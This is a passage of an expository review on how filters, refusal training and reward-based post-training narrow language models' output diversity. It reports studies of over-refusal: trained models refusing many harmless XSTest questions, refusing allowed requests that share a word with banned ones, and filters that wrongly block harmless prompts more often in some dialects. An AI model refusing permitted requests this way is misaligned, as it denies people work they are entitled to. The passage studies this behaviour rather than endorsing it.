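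Kirchenbauer and colleagues replaced the ban on red tokens with a soft rule that adds a constant to the scores of green tokens. With a constant of 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If the model has many equally likely choices, it picks a green token 88% of the time and loses 0.47 bits of entropy instead of 1. If "Obama" is red and starts with a probability of 0.99, its probability falls to about 0.96.

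With this weaker rule, the test still recognized 98.4% of about 500 texts, each 200 tokens long, from the small model OPT-1.3B. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green.

A watermark of this kind can make a text look more diverse. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a later watermark that also biases token scores. In a comparison of about 7,000 Llama 2 7B texts per version, the watermarked texts had more distinct words and word pairs and fewer repeated three-word sequences than the unmarked texts. The bias makes each text less repetitive by steering the model away from its most likely tokens. But this doesn't show that the model can write a larger number of different texts, because the bias also makes about half of all tokens less likely at each step.

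Other designs keep hard bans but restrict their use. Wouters forbids the red list only at steps where this should do little damage to the text. *HATS* (2025) divides the vocabulary into three lists, and the model should favour one, slightly avoid another and never use the third. It keeps the forbidden list small to prevent noticeable changes in meaning.

### Filters on whole responses

Some companies run each finished response through a separate classifier and block it if it seems harmful. This is a response ban, and it rarely blocks anything in ordinary use. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of use, and a response filter blocked 0.11% of the responses. A different filter blocked 4.07% of responses to prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset of toxic requests, and the company's own filter blocked 9.6% in a test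 set with many harmful requests.

In the replay, about four fifths of the blocked responses answered prompts that an automatic grader classified as harmless. Some of these blocks may have been correct, because a model can still give a harmful answer to a harmless prompt.

Hu and colleagues measured usefulness and harm but not variety. Based on the formulas, the effect on variety seems to depend on what the user gets instead of the blocked answer. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt have 300 bits of entropy, the filter blocks 4% of them, and the blocked answers are as varied as the others. If the program draws again until an answer passes, the entropy falls by about 0.25 bits. If it shows the same notice for every blocked answer, the entropy falls by 4% of 300, or 12 bits.

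Another model can also rewrite blocked responses. In the test with many harmful requests, this reduced the share of blocked responses from 9.6% to 0.24%. Hu and colleagues examined 109 rewritten responses, of which 72 were refusals that referred to the user's request. These refusals averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the originals. The rewriting model also used stock phrases, with about 39% of these refusals containing "violates our policy" and 38% containing "I can't assist".

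The size of the forbidden set depends heavily on which filter a company chooses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for training data with three classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs. The classifiers flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. Most of one classifier's flags were for supposed violations of privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters is designed to detect.

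Filters also affect some dialects more than others. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests filters on image requests written in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was about the same as for standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower. These filters screen prompts, but a response filter with the same bias would remove more of the model's output in some dialects than in others.

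The language of the request can matter too. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot consistently blocked election questions most often in English, and that it blocked 28% of them in Dutch.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found a similar bias against certain subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of a model's texts but in 4.1% of those that a toxicity classifier flagged. For a model trained on text from which the classifier had removed toxic passages, the word appeared in 30.2% of flagged texts. One of the researchers read 50 of the texts and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

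Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that filters kept them from writing about the subjects they wanted. Several said they normally begin with offensive or unfinished material and revise it later, but that the filters removed it before they could try it out.

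## How much diversity is lost in refusal training and the rest of post-training?

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests, whereas a response filter acts after the model has finished writing. Post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems. To measure how much diversity refusal training removes, researchers have to change only the refusal examples. Most studies of lost diversity instead compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version that has gone through all of post-training. These studies measure diversity much better, but they cannot separate the effect of refusal training from that of the rest of post-training.

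People often confuse evidence about refusal training with evidence about the rest of post-training. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that many attribute the sameness of models' answers to safety-focused post-training, and cites Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) among others. Their paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the finding that this training makes summaries more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. That finding is weak evidence about refusals because summarizing a text seldom calls for one.

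### Refusals with and without an apology

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. Most of the refusals begin with a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim prepared versions of the refusals with both parts, with only the statement, and with only the explanation, and kept the requests, ordinary instructions and training settings the same.

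Models that learned only from explanations still refused. When asked how to blow up a house, one replied that this is highly illegal and dangerous.

To see how varied the openings were, Kim and Kim calculated the entropy of the first token for 250 prompts of each type. In bits, the averages are:

| Model | Refusals in training | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Ordinary instructions |
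|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and explanation | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explanation only | 1.60 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and explanation | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | Explanation only | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement and explanation | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Explanation only | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Statement and explanation | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
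| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanation only | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

When Llama's training data includes the stock statement, its effective number of first tokens after a harmful request is 1.04, compared with 3 without the statement. On ordinary instructions, the difference in entropy is at most 0.2 bits, and in Mistral and Gemma it is too small to distinguish from zero.

The low entropy after harmful requests is roughly what refusal training aims for, and the lost variety matters to few users. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a trained model's response to such a request as a mixture of refusal patterns, each with little variation. By the chain rule, eight equally likely patterns with 2 bits of variation each have at most 5 bits of entropy in total, however long the refusals are.

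The figures for harmless requests that sound dangerous are more worrying, because nobody meant to forbid those answers. XSTest is a collection of such questions. Kim and Kim had a language model grade the answers and count evasive ones as refusals. These are the shares of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused:

| Refusals in training | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
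| Statement and explanation | 61% | 51% | 56% | 63% |
| Statement only | 52% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| One of 15 different statements, and explanation | 45% | 37% | 56% | 57% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 56% | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Explanation only | 29% | 25% | 32% | 35% |

Leaving out the statement roughly halved false refusals. The models still complied with at most 6% of each of two sets of harmful requests, compared with 3% when the statement was present.

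Adding the thank-you phrase to every explanation raised false refusals in all four models, even though the phrase contains no refusal. So part of the problem seems to be that all the refusals open the same way, whatever the wording. Varying the statement helped three of the models but not Gemma, and Mistral then complied with about 10% of harmful requests.

In another test, Kim and Kim attached the statement only to the 50 or so refusals whose request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting (such as shooting photos or goals), compared with 88% when no refusal had a statement. Its compliance with questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed, but compliance with those containing "money" fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word was chosen. A model can therefore learn to refuse allowed requests because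 they share a single word with refused ones.

A false refusal can remove far more entropy than the first token suggests. An ordinary answer can easily have more than 50 bits of entropy, and a model that always refuses the question keeps only the few bits in its refusals. But XSTest contains only questions that sound dangerous, so false refusals should be much rarer in everyday use.

Both versions in the entropy table had refusal training, so the differences show the effect of a stock opening, not of learning to refuse. The entropy covers only one token, and the explanation after a fixed opening may be as varied as before. Kim and Kim always took the most likely token in the false-refusal tests, which gives one answer per question and therefore doesn't measure variety. The ranking of the three main versions stayed the same with up to 2,048 refusals and in models with up to 72 billion parameters,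 so small scale is probably not the main weakness.

### Other comparisons that isolate safety training

Researchers seem to have published few other comparisons of this kind, and most of those cover safety and usefulness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes two versions of a small reasoning model that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give as helpful an answer as safety allows. Sampling both versions 50 times on each of many harmless prompts would answer much of the question about diversity, but it would not show what the model was like without safety training.

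The order of training can matter as much as the refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned in separate steps to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they could not answer. Learning to refuse harmful requests first substantially reduced general capability and the number of correct answers. When the steps were reversed, the models kept both and still refused. These results are about ability, not diversity, but they make it unlikely that a given set of refusals always reduces diversity by the same amount.

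The closest thing to a controlled measurement of diversity comes from *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which compares several ways to discourage a model from producing toxic passages or personal data. It measures diversity as the entropy of single words over 2,048 samples. Removing bad passages from the training data lowered diversity somewhat, as did labelling passages as good or bad. Other methods kept diversity about level but made texts slightly more repetitive, and no method caused it to collapse.

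That is mildly reassuring about content bans, but the models did not learn to refuse anything. The measure also pools the words of all samples, which can hide a loss of variety among the answers to each prompt. Safety training may well make assistants' answers more alike, but there is too little controlled evidence to say by how much.

### From twelve choices to about one

The evidence on post-training as a whole is much stronger. Yang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories. Post-training divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of some responses, the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2, a loss of 3.3 bits per token. If that difference held for five tokens, it would total about 17 bits, and the base model would have about 100,000 times as many effective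 openings.

The ratio was highest, at about 10, when the prompt was a string of random characters, and generally lowest in the OLMo 2 models. Yang and colleagues also found that, on every task, post-training affected the branching factor of Llama models far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

These ratios depend on the sampling settings. Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for their main results. At a temperature of 0.6, most of the difference between the base model Llama-3-70B and its post-trained version disappeared on science and engineering questions, where they measured branching factors of 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the post-trained one.

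The base model's extra variety also included many mistakes. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and stopped cutting off unlikely tokens, the base model's accuracy on such questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

Older comparisons give similar results. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reports an average entropy per token of 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its post-trained version, about a third less. Its conclusion that the post-trained model cannot produce answers with varied meanings is too strong. Entropy of 0.96 per token adds up to at least 190 bits over 200 tokens, which leaves ample room for different meanings but doesn't guarantee them.

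Yang and colleagues tested why the branching factor usually falls during a response by replacing the beginning of the response with an equally long block of random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, both before and after post-training. A model apparently becomes more predictable as it builds on its own text, and post-training makes this happen at a lower branching factor.

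### A base model with an assistant's opening words

Yang and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's words are enough to narrow a base model. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but the much smaller assistant Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model already has predictable ways to continue, and that words such as "Sure" lead to them.

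The chain rule for entropy shows how a few words can have such a large effect. Suppose a base model treats a question as something to answer half the time and as the start of an online discussion the other half. If the answers have 10 bits of entropy and the discussions have 90, the total is 1 + ½·10 + ½·90 = 51 bits. Forcing an opening that appears only in answers leaves 10 bits. Entropy falls by 41 bits, but the divergence from the base model is only 1 bit because the model would have answered the question half the time anyway.

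Part of the measured drop may come from the method, since the assistant intervenes where the base model is least certain. The test does show that a short opening can narrow a base model's output, but post-training could also narrow the text that follows the opening.

When comparing base and post-trained models, Yang and colleagues gave the post-trained models their official chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns, so the ratios combine the effects of training and format.

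### Olmo 3 at 13 stages of training

Most companies release only a finished model. The makers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, published the intermediate versions as well, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to follow diversity through the training. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. All of them start from the same base model:

- The Think versions first learned from 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning, which came from two other models. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
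- The Instruct versions went through the same three stages with broader data and without written-out reasoning. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model.
- The six RL-Zero versions had only reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity by embedding distance. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

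| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The two fully trained models end up with nearly the same diversity. Almost all of the Think model's loss occurs in fine-tuning. The Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model and restored some diversity, so the Instruct model seems to lose less at that stage. Preference training then removed that gain. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model count as about 3.4 dissimilar ones, and 16 from either finished model count as about 1.8.

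The averages hide large differences between tasks. Here is the share of semantic diversity retained on some of them:

| Task | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 20% | 18% | 94% |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 33% | 26% | 71% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 22% | 22% | 95% |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 21% | 33% | 99% |
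| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Geometry | 62% | 51% | 92% |

The loss on contested questions is probably the most serious, because people have good reasons to disagree about them. However, the contradiction score on these questions fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 in the Think model, so its answers still contradict each other more often than they imply each other. In the Instruct model, the score fell to 0.95.

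The loss of diversity is harder to judge in stories. A language model rated the finished models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of pairs, so readers may gain more from the better writing than they lose in variety. The RL-Zero models kept all of the diversity, but their stories won only about half of the comparisons. On school mathematics, these models' first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning alone preserved diversity partly because it changed the models little.

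Lexical diversity rose on average while semantic diversity fell. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the corrected distinct n-gram score rose from 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in both finished models. For the Think model's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20. On five tasks, mostly mathematics and code, the n-gram score fell in both finished models. Some of the increase on other tasks may come from less repetition within each answer, because the score does not separate this from differences between answers. A researcher who used only this score would have concluded that post-training made Olmo 3 more diverse.

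Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out reasoning. They report that this restored diversity on none of the tasks, and conclude that the narrowing is in the trained model, not its output format. This holds for most tasks, but their figures for summaries contradict it. On short summaries of online posts, the embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and on both kinds of news summary it roughly doubled. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added variety is probably error.

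The comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusals, because Olmo 3's training data changed in many ways at once. All 13 versions also come from one model family and are the same size.

### Removing wrong answers, or narrowing the right ones

A model becomes less diverse when it stops making mistakes, and that loss should not count as harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the embedding distance among all answers with the distance among correct answers, using six tasks where a program can check the answers. If post-training only removed wrong answers by exact conditioning, the distance among correct answers would not change.

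The table below gives Karouzos and colleagues' results for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last two columns give the share of the total fall in diversity that remains when only correct answers count. The first is calculated from the distances in the table, and the second is the share stated in the paper's text.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Narrowing among correct answers | Share stated in the text |
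|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with a checkable format (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | below 10% |

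The two sets of shares mostly agree on the ranking, except on MBPP. The text probably swaps the two parts there, since removing wrong answers accounts for 38% of the loss and narrowing among correct answers for the other 62%. The Think model's narrowing share on MBPP is similar, at 65%. So on five of the six tasks, most of the loss is narrowing among correct answers. On the sixth, HumanEval, almost all of it comes from removing wrong answers.

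The HumanEval figure is also the least certain. A prompt is included only if at least two of its 16 answers are correct, and the base model solved few of the problems. Its correct answers come mainly from the easier problems, while the finished model's come from nearly the whole set.

On school mathematics, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, and at least one of its 16 answers was right in 95% of cases. The post-trained models did hardly better by the 16-answer measure. Post-training mostly made the models reliable at problems the base model could already solve sometimes.

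Repeated attempts help a more reliable model less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Someone who wants to see several methods will mostly get one, though this is no loss for someone who just wants the right number.

Stories and contested questions have no list of correct answers, so the lost outputs can't be separated into valid answers and nonsense. An unknown share of them may be nonsense not worth recovering.

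### Which stage removes the most

Olmo 3 loses most of its diversity in fine-tuning, but other models do not always do so. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of stories at several training stages for two OLMo 2 models and a set of models from the open RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tracks diversity in Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, by grouping ten answers to each of 200 questions by similar wording and counting the groups.

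| Model | Measure | Loss in fine-tuning | Loss in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | Branching factor | 42% | 21% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Branching factor | 15% | 26% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | Branching factor | 42% | 4% |
| Zephyr, 7B | Groups among ten answers | 7% | 7% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Embedding distance | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Embedding distance | 38% | 23% |

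The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Fine-tuning removes more diversity in four of the six rows, but no stage is always the main cause.

*The Alignment Tax* nevertheless calls preference training the primary driver, because the share of questions where all ten of Zephyr's answers fell into a single group of similar answers rose from 0% to 1.5% in fine-tuning and then to 4.0% in preference training. But the average number of groups fell about equally in both stages, from 9.3 to 8.6 and then to 8.0, so the evidence that one stage is mainly responsible is weak. Zephyr also remained far more varied than Qwen3-14B, which gave ten similar answers to 28.5% of the questions, so differences between training recipes and models may matter more than the stage.

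The loss of diversity also depends on the method of preference training. In the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF models, Yang and colleagues found the same fall, from 2.35 to 2.17, for DPO and for a standard form of reinforcement learning. The fall was smaller for a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers.

Some work finds no loss of diversity in this stage. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts answers as different only if the difference matters for the task. By this measure, diversity did not collapse during preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sometimes rose, even on questions with one right answer, where more variety is unwelcome. But this model had already been through a full round of post-training. The result fits the Think versions of Olmo 3, which had little diversity left for preference training to remove.

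### Random numbers that stop depending on the question

Requests for random numbers are a convenient test of diversity, because a program can list the allowed answers and count how often each occurs. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts found that common post-training recipes make models worse at being unpredictable. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tracked this change across the stages of training in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They used 15 tasks, such as choosing a digit or rolling a die, and introduced each with 100 phrases, from "drum roll" to formal announcements. For every phrase, they collected 2,000 answers from OLMo 2 and from Tulu 3, which is based on Llama.

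In the base models, the phrase strongly affected the answers. One phrase made 7 the most common digit, and another made 1 the most common. After fine-tuning, every phrase produced nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely resembled one that the base model had produced for some phrase. Preference training and reinforcement learning then moved more probability to that distribution's most common answers. Their share rose by 43% in OLMo 2 and 28% in Tulu 3, relative to the base models. The main exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500, where the share did not rise as expected.

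The resemblance to an earlier distribution is less striking than it sounds, because Samanta and colleagues chose the closest of 100 candidates after seeing the result. That choice doesn't affect the finding that all the phrases converged.

Measuring entropy one prompt at a time can completely miss a loss of diversity across prompts. Suppose users ask a base model for a digit in ten equally common phrasings, and the model always gives a different digit for each. The entropy for any single phrasing is zero, but the entropy of the answers across all users is 3.3 bits. If fine-tuning makes the model answer 7 to every phrasing, the entropy per prompt is still zero, but the entropy across users also falls to zero.

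## Do bans explain the diversity that trained models lose?

The random-digit tests suggest that bans don't fully explain the loss of diversity, because the answers converged even though every digit stayed allowed throughout training. Most prompts don't have a fixed list of allowed answers, but we can still calculate how large and varied the forbidden set would have to be to account for a given loss of diversity.

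### Two hundred bits to explain

In a hypothetical example, a base model's 200-token responses to a prompt have 400 bits of entropy, which is 2 bits per token, or a branching factor of 4. Post-training halves the branching factor and leaves the length unchanged, so the responses lose 200 bits. Halving is at the mild end of the range that Yang and colleagues measured.

If training did nothing except remove forbidden outputs by exact conditioning, the entropy-loss identity tells us how much entropy those outputs must have had:

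$$H_B = 400 + \frac{200(1-\varepsilon) - h(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

| Probability of the forbidden outputs | Entropy they need (bits per token) | Equivalent choices per token | Divergence cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | impossible | 0.01 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 2,000 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 4 | 3.32 |

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows at most 16.6 bits per token, which rules out the 1% row. If the forbidden outputs have less than about 6% of the probability, banning them can't remove 200 bits, even if every one is a string of random tokens. The 10% row is possible in principle, but it requires 2,000 effective choices per token, which is close to random text. The highest branching factor that Yang and colleagues found was 12. If the forbidden outputs had that branching factor at all 200 tokens, they would need nearly 40% of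 the probability for a ban to remove 200 bits.

If a ban covers 50% of what the model used to write, the forbidden outputs need only 3 bits of entropy per token to account for the lost diversity, an unremarkable amount for a base model. So a ban can explain the loss if it covers a large part of the model's original output and that part was much more varied than the rest.

### Ordinary requests, harmful requests and incoherent text

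Ordinary requests don't meet these conditions if the ban is on harmful content. In the replay by Hu and colleagues, a filter blocked 0.11% of responses. Removing that share by exact conditioning could lower the entropy of our 200-token responses by at most about 3 bits, and by about 0.01 bits if the blocked responses were as varied as the others. A base model probably writes more objectionable text than the assistant in that replay, but even blocking ten times that share would raise the limit only to about 33 bits.

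Banned words in the prompt don't seem to have a large effect either. In one task, Yang and colleagues varied how many banned words the prompt listed. Across their tasks, adding such detail mainly changed where the branching factor started and how fast it fell. The branching factor later settled at roughly the same level regardless of how much detail the prompt contained.

Harmful requests are different, because a base model might comply with most of them. The 90% row then applies, and its figures look plausible. The forbidden answers would need an entropy of 2.1 bits per token, and the allowed ones would be left with 1 bit. But refusal training can narrow the output much further, as with the nearly fixed first token in Kim and Kim's Llama model. Removing the harmful answers would not by itself make the remaining ones start with the same word.

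Bans best explain the loss of a base model's incoherent output. Given a question, a base model may add more questions, imitate a web page or drift into another topic. These continuations could easily make up half of the probability and be more varied than real answers. Mathematically, training the model to stop writing them bans a very large set of sequences, although few people would have this in mind when they blame safety rules for dull answers.

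### A refusal replaces the allowed answers too

A rule for a communication channel removes some sequences and leaves the others available, but refusal training usually does something else. Suppose 60% of a base model's responses to a request for lock-picking instructions contain material the developer wants to forbid. The other 40% might describe the history of locks, recommend a locksmith or explain the law. Exact conditioning would remove the forbidden responses and keep the rest in their old proportions. The resulting distribution's divergence from the base model would be log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits. If the forbidden responses were as varied as the allowed ones, an initial entropy of 400 bits would fall to about 399.

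Suppose the trained model always gives one stock refusal, to which the base model assigned a probability of 2^-30, or about one in a billion. This model also satisfies the ban, but its divergence from the base model is 30 bits and its entropy is zero. The ban requires only 1.3 of those bits. The other 28.7 come from putting all the probability on a single allowed response. A program that samples repeatedly from the base model would need 2.5 drafts on average to get a response that passes the filter, and about a billion to get this particular refusal.

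We could still call the refusal a ban, but it would then forbid every text except the refusal itself, even a harmless history of locks. The entropy lost would depend on the replacement text and hardly at all on how much harmful text was removed.

Real refusals are less extreme, particularly when they include reasons instead of starting with a stock phrase. For a dangerous request, a developer may also prefer a predictable refusal to varied answers, some of which might reveal too much.

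### What reward training aims for

Refusal examples are only one part of post-training. In preference training and reinforcement learning, developers often reward good responses and add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \parallel p)$$

where $p$ is the original model, $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is in nats here. The best possible distribution is

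$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta D(\pi \parallel p_\beta)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi = p_\beta$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as a form of Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

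A ban is a limiting case of this target. If every allowed response has a reward of 0 and every forbidden one has a reward of −1, training with β = 0.1 should make each forbidden response about 22,000 times less likely relative to the allowed ones. As β approaches zero, the probability of a forbidden response also approaches zero, and the target becomes the original model's distribution conditioned on the response being allowed. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* for rewards that only distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The allowed responses keep their relative probabilities at every value of β because they all have the same reward.

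Most preference training uses graded rewards, which also favour some allowed responses over others. As a result, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) report in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, the average reward divided by β, plus the average log-probability under the original model, is almost constant across large batches of texts from the trained model. Batches with a higher reward therefore consist of texts that were, on average, less likely under the original model. They found this trade-off in publicly available models. If training had only imposed a ban, all the remaining texts would have the same reward, so the trade-off would not exist.

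The formula alone can't show that rewards caused a particular loss of diversity. Tan and colleagues point out that even if a model's developers never used an explicit reward, the trained model can be written in this form by working backwards from its probabilities to a "secret" reward function.

### How small differences in reward narrow the output

A base model suggests three gifts for a gardener (a book, a rose and a spade) with equal probability. None of them is forbidden, but a reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The target distribution then depends on β:

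| β | Book | Rose | Spade | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.0007 | 1.0 |

With a weak penalty, the model recommends a book almost every time, although the rose scored nearly as well. How strongly it favors the book depends on the difference in reward divided by β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that at a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They argue that mode collapse, in which a model settles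 on one or a few of the good answers it could give, often isn't a failure of training, because a model that reached its target perfectly would be just as narrow.

Human raters are one source of such differences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer responses the base model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. We can put this preference into the formula by adding α ln *p*(*y*) to the reward. If all else is equal, the target is then proportional to

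$$p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

which has the same effect on whole responses as lowering the temperature. When α equals β, the exponent is 2. For Shannon's source of four letters, squaring the probabilities reduces the entropy from 1.75 to 1.19 bits per letter. Over 200 letters, 113 bits disappear, and the source can still write every sequence it could write before.

The same effect could help explain why DPO reduced lexical diversity so much more than Paech and colleagues' method did. Both used the same list of phrases, so the difference must come from what the training did to the allowed text.

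The penalty can also be too strong relative to the reward, or the training can be too short. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some models end up more varied than the data they are meant to imitate, so a loss of diversity isn't inevitable.

### Narrowing when every correct answer earns the same reward

Rewards for mathematics and code are often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the formula, correct answers should keep their original proportions relative to each other, as they would under a ban, but in practice they often don't.

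GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, and rewarded both digits equally. They tried several values of β and repeated the training from different random starting points. In all but one of the runs with standard training, the model ended up writing only one digit, in most cases 1, which the base model had preferred.

They attribute such results to the target, since a digit that was rare in the base model stays relatively rare. But the target can't be the full explanation, because it never removes the less likely digit and cannot favour 2 in some runs if the base model favoured 1. Training must have added to the narrowing.

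A simplified training step shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, without a penalty, each answer's score changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The score of A rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and that of B by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A was twice as likely as B before the step and is 2.17 times as likely after it, whereas exact conditioning would have left the ratio at 2. The gap keeps widening as long as the model still makes mistakes. Once all its answers are correct, the average change in score is zero, but chance can still favour whichever answer comes up more often in a small sample.

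*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of diversity to the goal of maximizing average reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts that goal. Without a penalty, a model that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that gives a hundred different correct answers.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost diversity more to the direction of the divergence. Reinforcement learning in effect minimizes the divergence of the trained model from the target. This divergence is large if the model writes something the target excludes, but fairly small if the model leaves out part of what the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues object that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target whichever direction is minimized. Both can be right, because a model that could match the target may never reach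 it in an ordinary training run. Kruszewski and colleagues also tested a method that aims at exact conditioning and allows a choice between the two directions. On theorems with computer-checked proofs, the model proved the most theorems, with 256 attempts at each, under the settings that discouraged leaving out parts of the target.

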